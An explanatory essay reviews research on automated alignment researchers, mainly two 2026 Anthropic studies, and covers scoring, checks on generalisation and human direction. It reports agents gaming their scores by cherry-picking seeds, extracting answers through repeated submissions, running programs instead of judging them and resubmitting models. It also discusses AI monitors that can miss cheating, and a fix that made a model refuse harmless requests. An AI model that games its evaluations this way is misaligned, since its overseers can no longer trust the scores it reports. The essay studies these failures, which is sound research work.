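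It is harder to find a research equivalent of coverage. A computer can record which lines of a program have run, or which settings an agent has tried in a simulated world. For most research, the candidate measures include surprise, novelty and disagreement among reviewers, and an agent can pursue any of these without learning anything. An agent that looked for surprise could use its whole budget on random noise. Coverage is imperfect even in software, where the fuzzer that reaches the most code does not always find the most bugs. The proposal also assumes that someone has already defined the problem, so it offers little help when it would be better to ask a different question.

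Protecting the final check is the most convincing part, but it works only if the agent can't use it too often. An agent that submits enough false claims will eventually get one through by luck, as with papers sent to journal after journal, even if it sees only "pass" or "fail".

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two 2026 studies from the AI company Anthropic show what agents do with plentiful feedback on a well-defined problem. Both concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

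#### The April study

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. It is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

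If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

The agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and got a score each time. They also shared findings and code. Two researchers had spent seven days adapting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

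Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a coding task where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

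The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and tested the two leading methods on new kinds of tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The team allowed some retuning on the new tasks, so these figures may be slightly too high.

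A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system produced no clear improvement. Anthropic calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried at that scale.

#### The August study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) made the measure harder to exploit. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each method was a training program that ran for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and returned only overall scores.

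For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

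Two further checks tested the methods on unseen cases. The first used a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model all ten times. The second used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

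The study also measured whether gains on one benchmark carried over to others. When agents worked against just one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others. Three teams that each used one jailbreaking benchmark did no better on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

Even with several benchmarks, most of the real benefit had appeared by the middle of the rankings. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The pattern for prompt injection was similar. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the flattening as an open question. Still, it would be expected if the final gains on a leaderboard come mostly from luck and adaptation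 to the test.

Side effects need to be measured separately. In a longer run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the distance but refused too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check closed 22%. The check on general ability was looser. According to the full paper, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. These declines passed the check because it used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

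The comparison with people also needs care. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures they worked on. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the distance on deception and the humans 20%. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure uses the best of roughly 150 attempts in each run, which Chen and colleagues call "biased upwards". The best human proposal for deception came much closer to the agents' result. The researchers also never saw a score, so the results may reflect the value of feedback more than the quality of ideas.

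#### Who checked the methods

For each benchmark, people read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the answers were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

AI systems did most of the checking of the 1,601 methods. Before seeing any result, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper afterwards. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records and found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). None of these was a method that the study reports as a winner. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score.

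The short papers let a person follow what an agent did, but they aren't evidence that anyone read most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the two may miss the same problems. The 2.4% cheating rate includes only cheating that the monitors detected. Planting known examples of cheating among the records would show how many the monitors miss.

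In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the distance, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was working to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

### Questions with no agreed measure

Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a single, objective measure, and says that most alignment problems are not as neat. For many research questions, such as whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right or whether a safety argument is complete, nobody can write a program that returns a score.

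*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines what could go wrong when agents work on such questions. Agents might sabotage the work, or they might find no solution, in which case people at least know that they have failed. The paper focuses more on a third possibility, in which honest agents produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor the human reviewers detect. The developers then go ahead with a more capable system, wrongly believing that it is safe.

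The agents in both Anthropic studies made many mistakes, but low scores exposed most of them within hours. Without a score, all the later work can build on a mistake. If a project involved 20 decisions in sequence, each with a 5% chance of an uncaught error that ruined the later work, only 36% of such projects would end up sound.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda, distinguishes work towards a known destination from work in a promising direction. People can judge the first kind by its final output, but for the second they also have to know which paths the agents explored, which they abandoned and why, and then decide which to fund. The agenda, which doesn't yet have results, calls for tools that show people these decisions while the work is going on, and for studies of whether the tools help.

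Jha and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for writing papers, in which a named person must approve the scope, literature, method, evidence and claims in successive stages. In their first test, language models under pressure to cite many sources invented up to 25% of their references, but none when they followed the system's rules on evidence. This result supports the rules about citations, but the test didn't examine whether a person's approval leads to better project choices.

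### When people direct the agents

The Anthropic studies are the best evidence so far on human direction, and their results are mixed. In the April study, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point led to much better results than letting them all choose their own, because agents left to choose soon settled on similar ideas. Prescribing a detailed workflow made the results worse. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's specific idea with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and the human ideas made no difference. On one problem, giving five agents each a different human idea widened the search at first, but the agents converged again within about 20 methods.

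A starting idea may matter little when an agent can test 150 alternatives and see a score for each. People contributed more by choosing what to measure, since a badly chosen benchmark produced methods that didn't work elsewhere. On a question without a score, agents would find it harder to correct a bad starting idea, and human judgement would probably have more influence, whether helpful or harmful.

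Feedback from people can also arrive too late. A paper in the AgentRxiv experiment took about 1.4 hours on average, so one laboratory running without a break could write some 120 papers in a week. If a person needed a week to find a false paper, all the papers written since could already depend on it. Pausing the agents until someone has checked each paper would prevent this but slow them down greatly. A compromise is to start by checking the papers that many later projects cite.

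Agents may also ignore feedback that arrives in time. When He and colleagues put their two readings at the top of the agent's instructions, the agent never mentioned them during an entire run. It used them only when it had to respond after every experiment. An agent could just as easily ignore a reviewer's comment in a long file, so whoever runs it should require it to reply with what it will do differently.

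Wrong feedback is the hardest to detect. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* warns that tired or overloaded people may give bad guidance, or accept whatever option the agent presents most favourably. A person supervising 12 agents that each make 10 important decisions a day would have four minutes per decision in an eight-hour day.

Experts also misjudge ideas when they have plenty of time. Wen and colleagues write that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had set the budget by their own expectations, they would have cut those projects and never learned of the mistake. Running a few randomly chosen rejected projects would reveal such mistakes, just as sending some papers rejected at triage to full review would reveal errors in triage.
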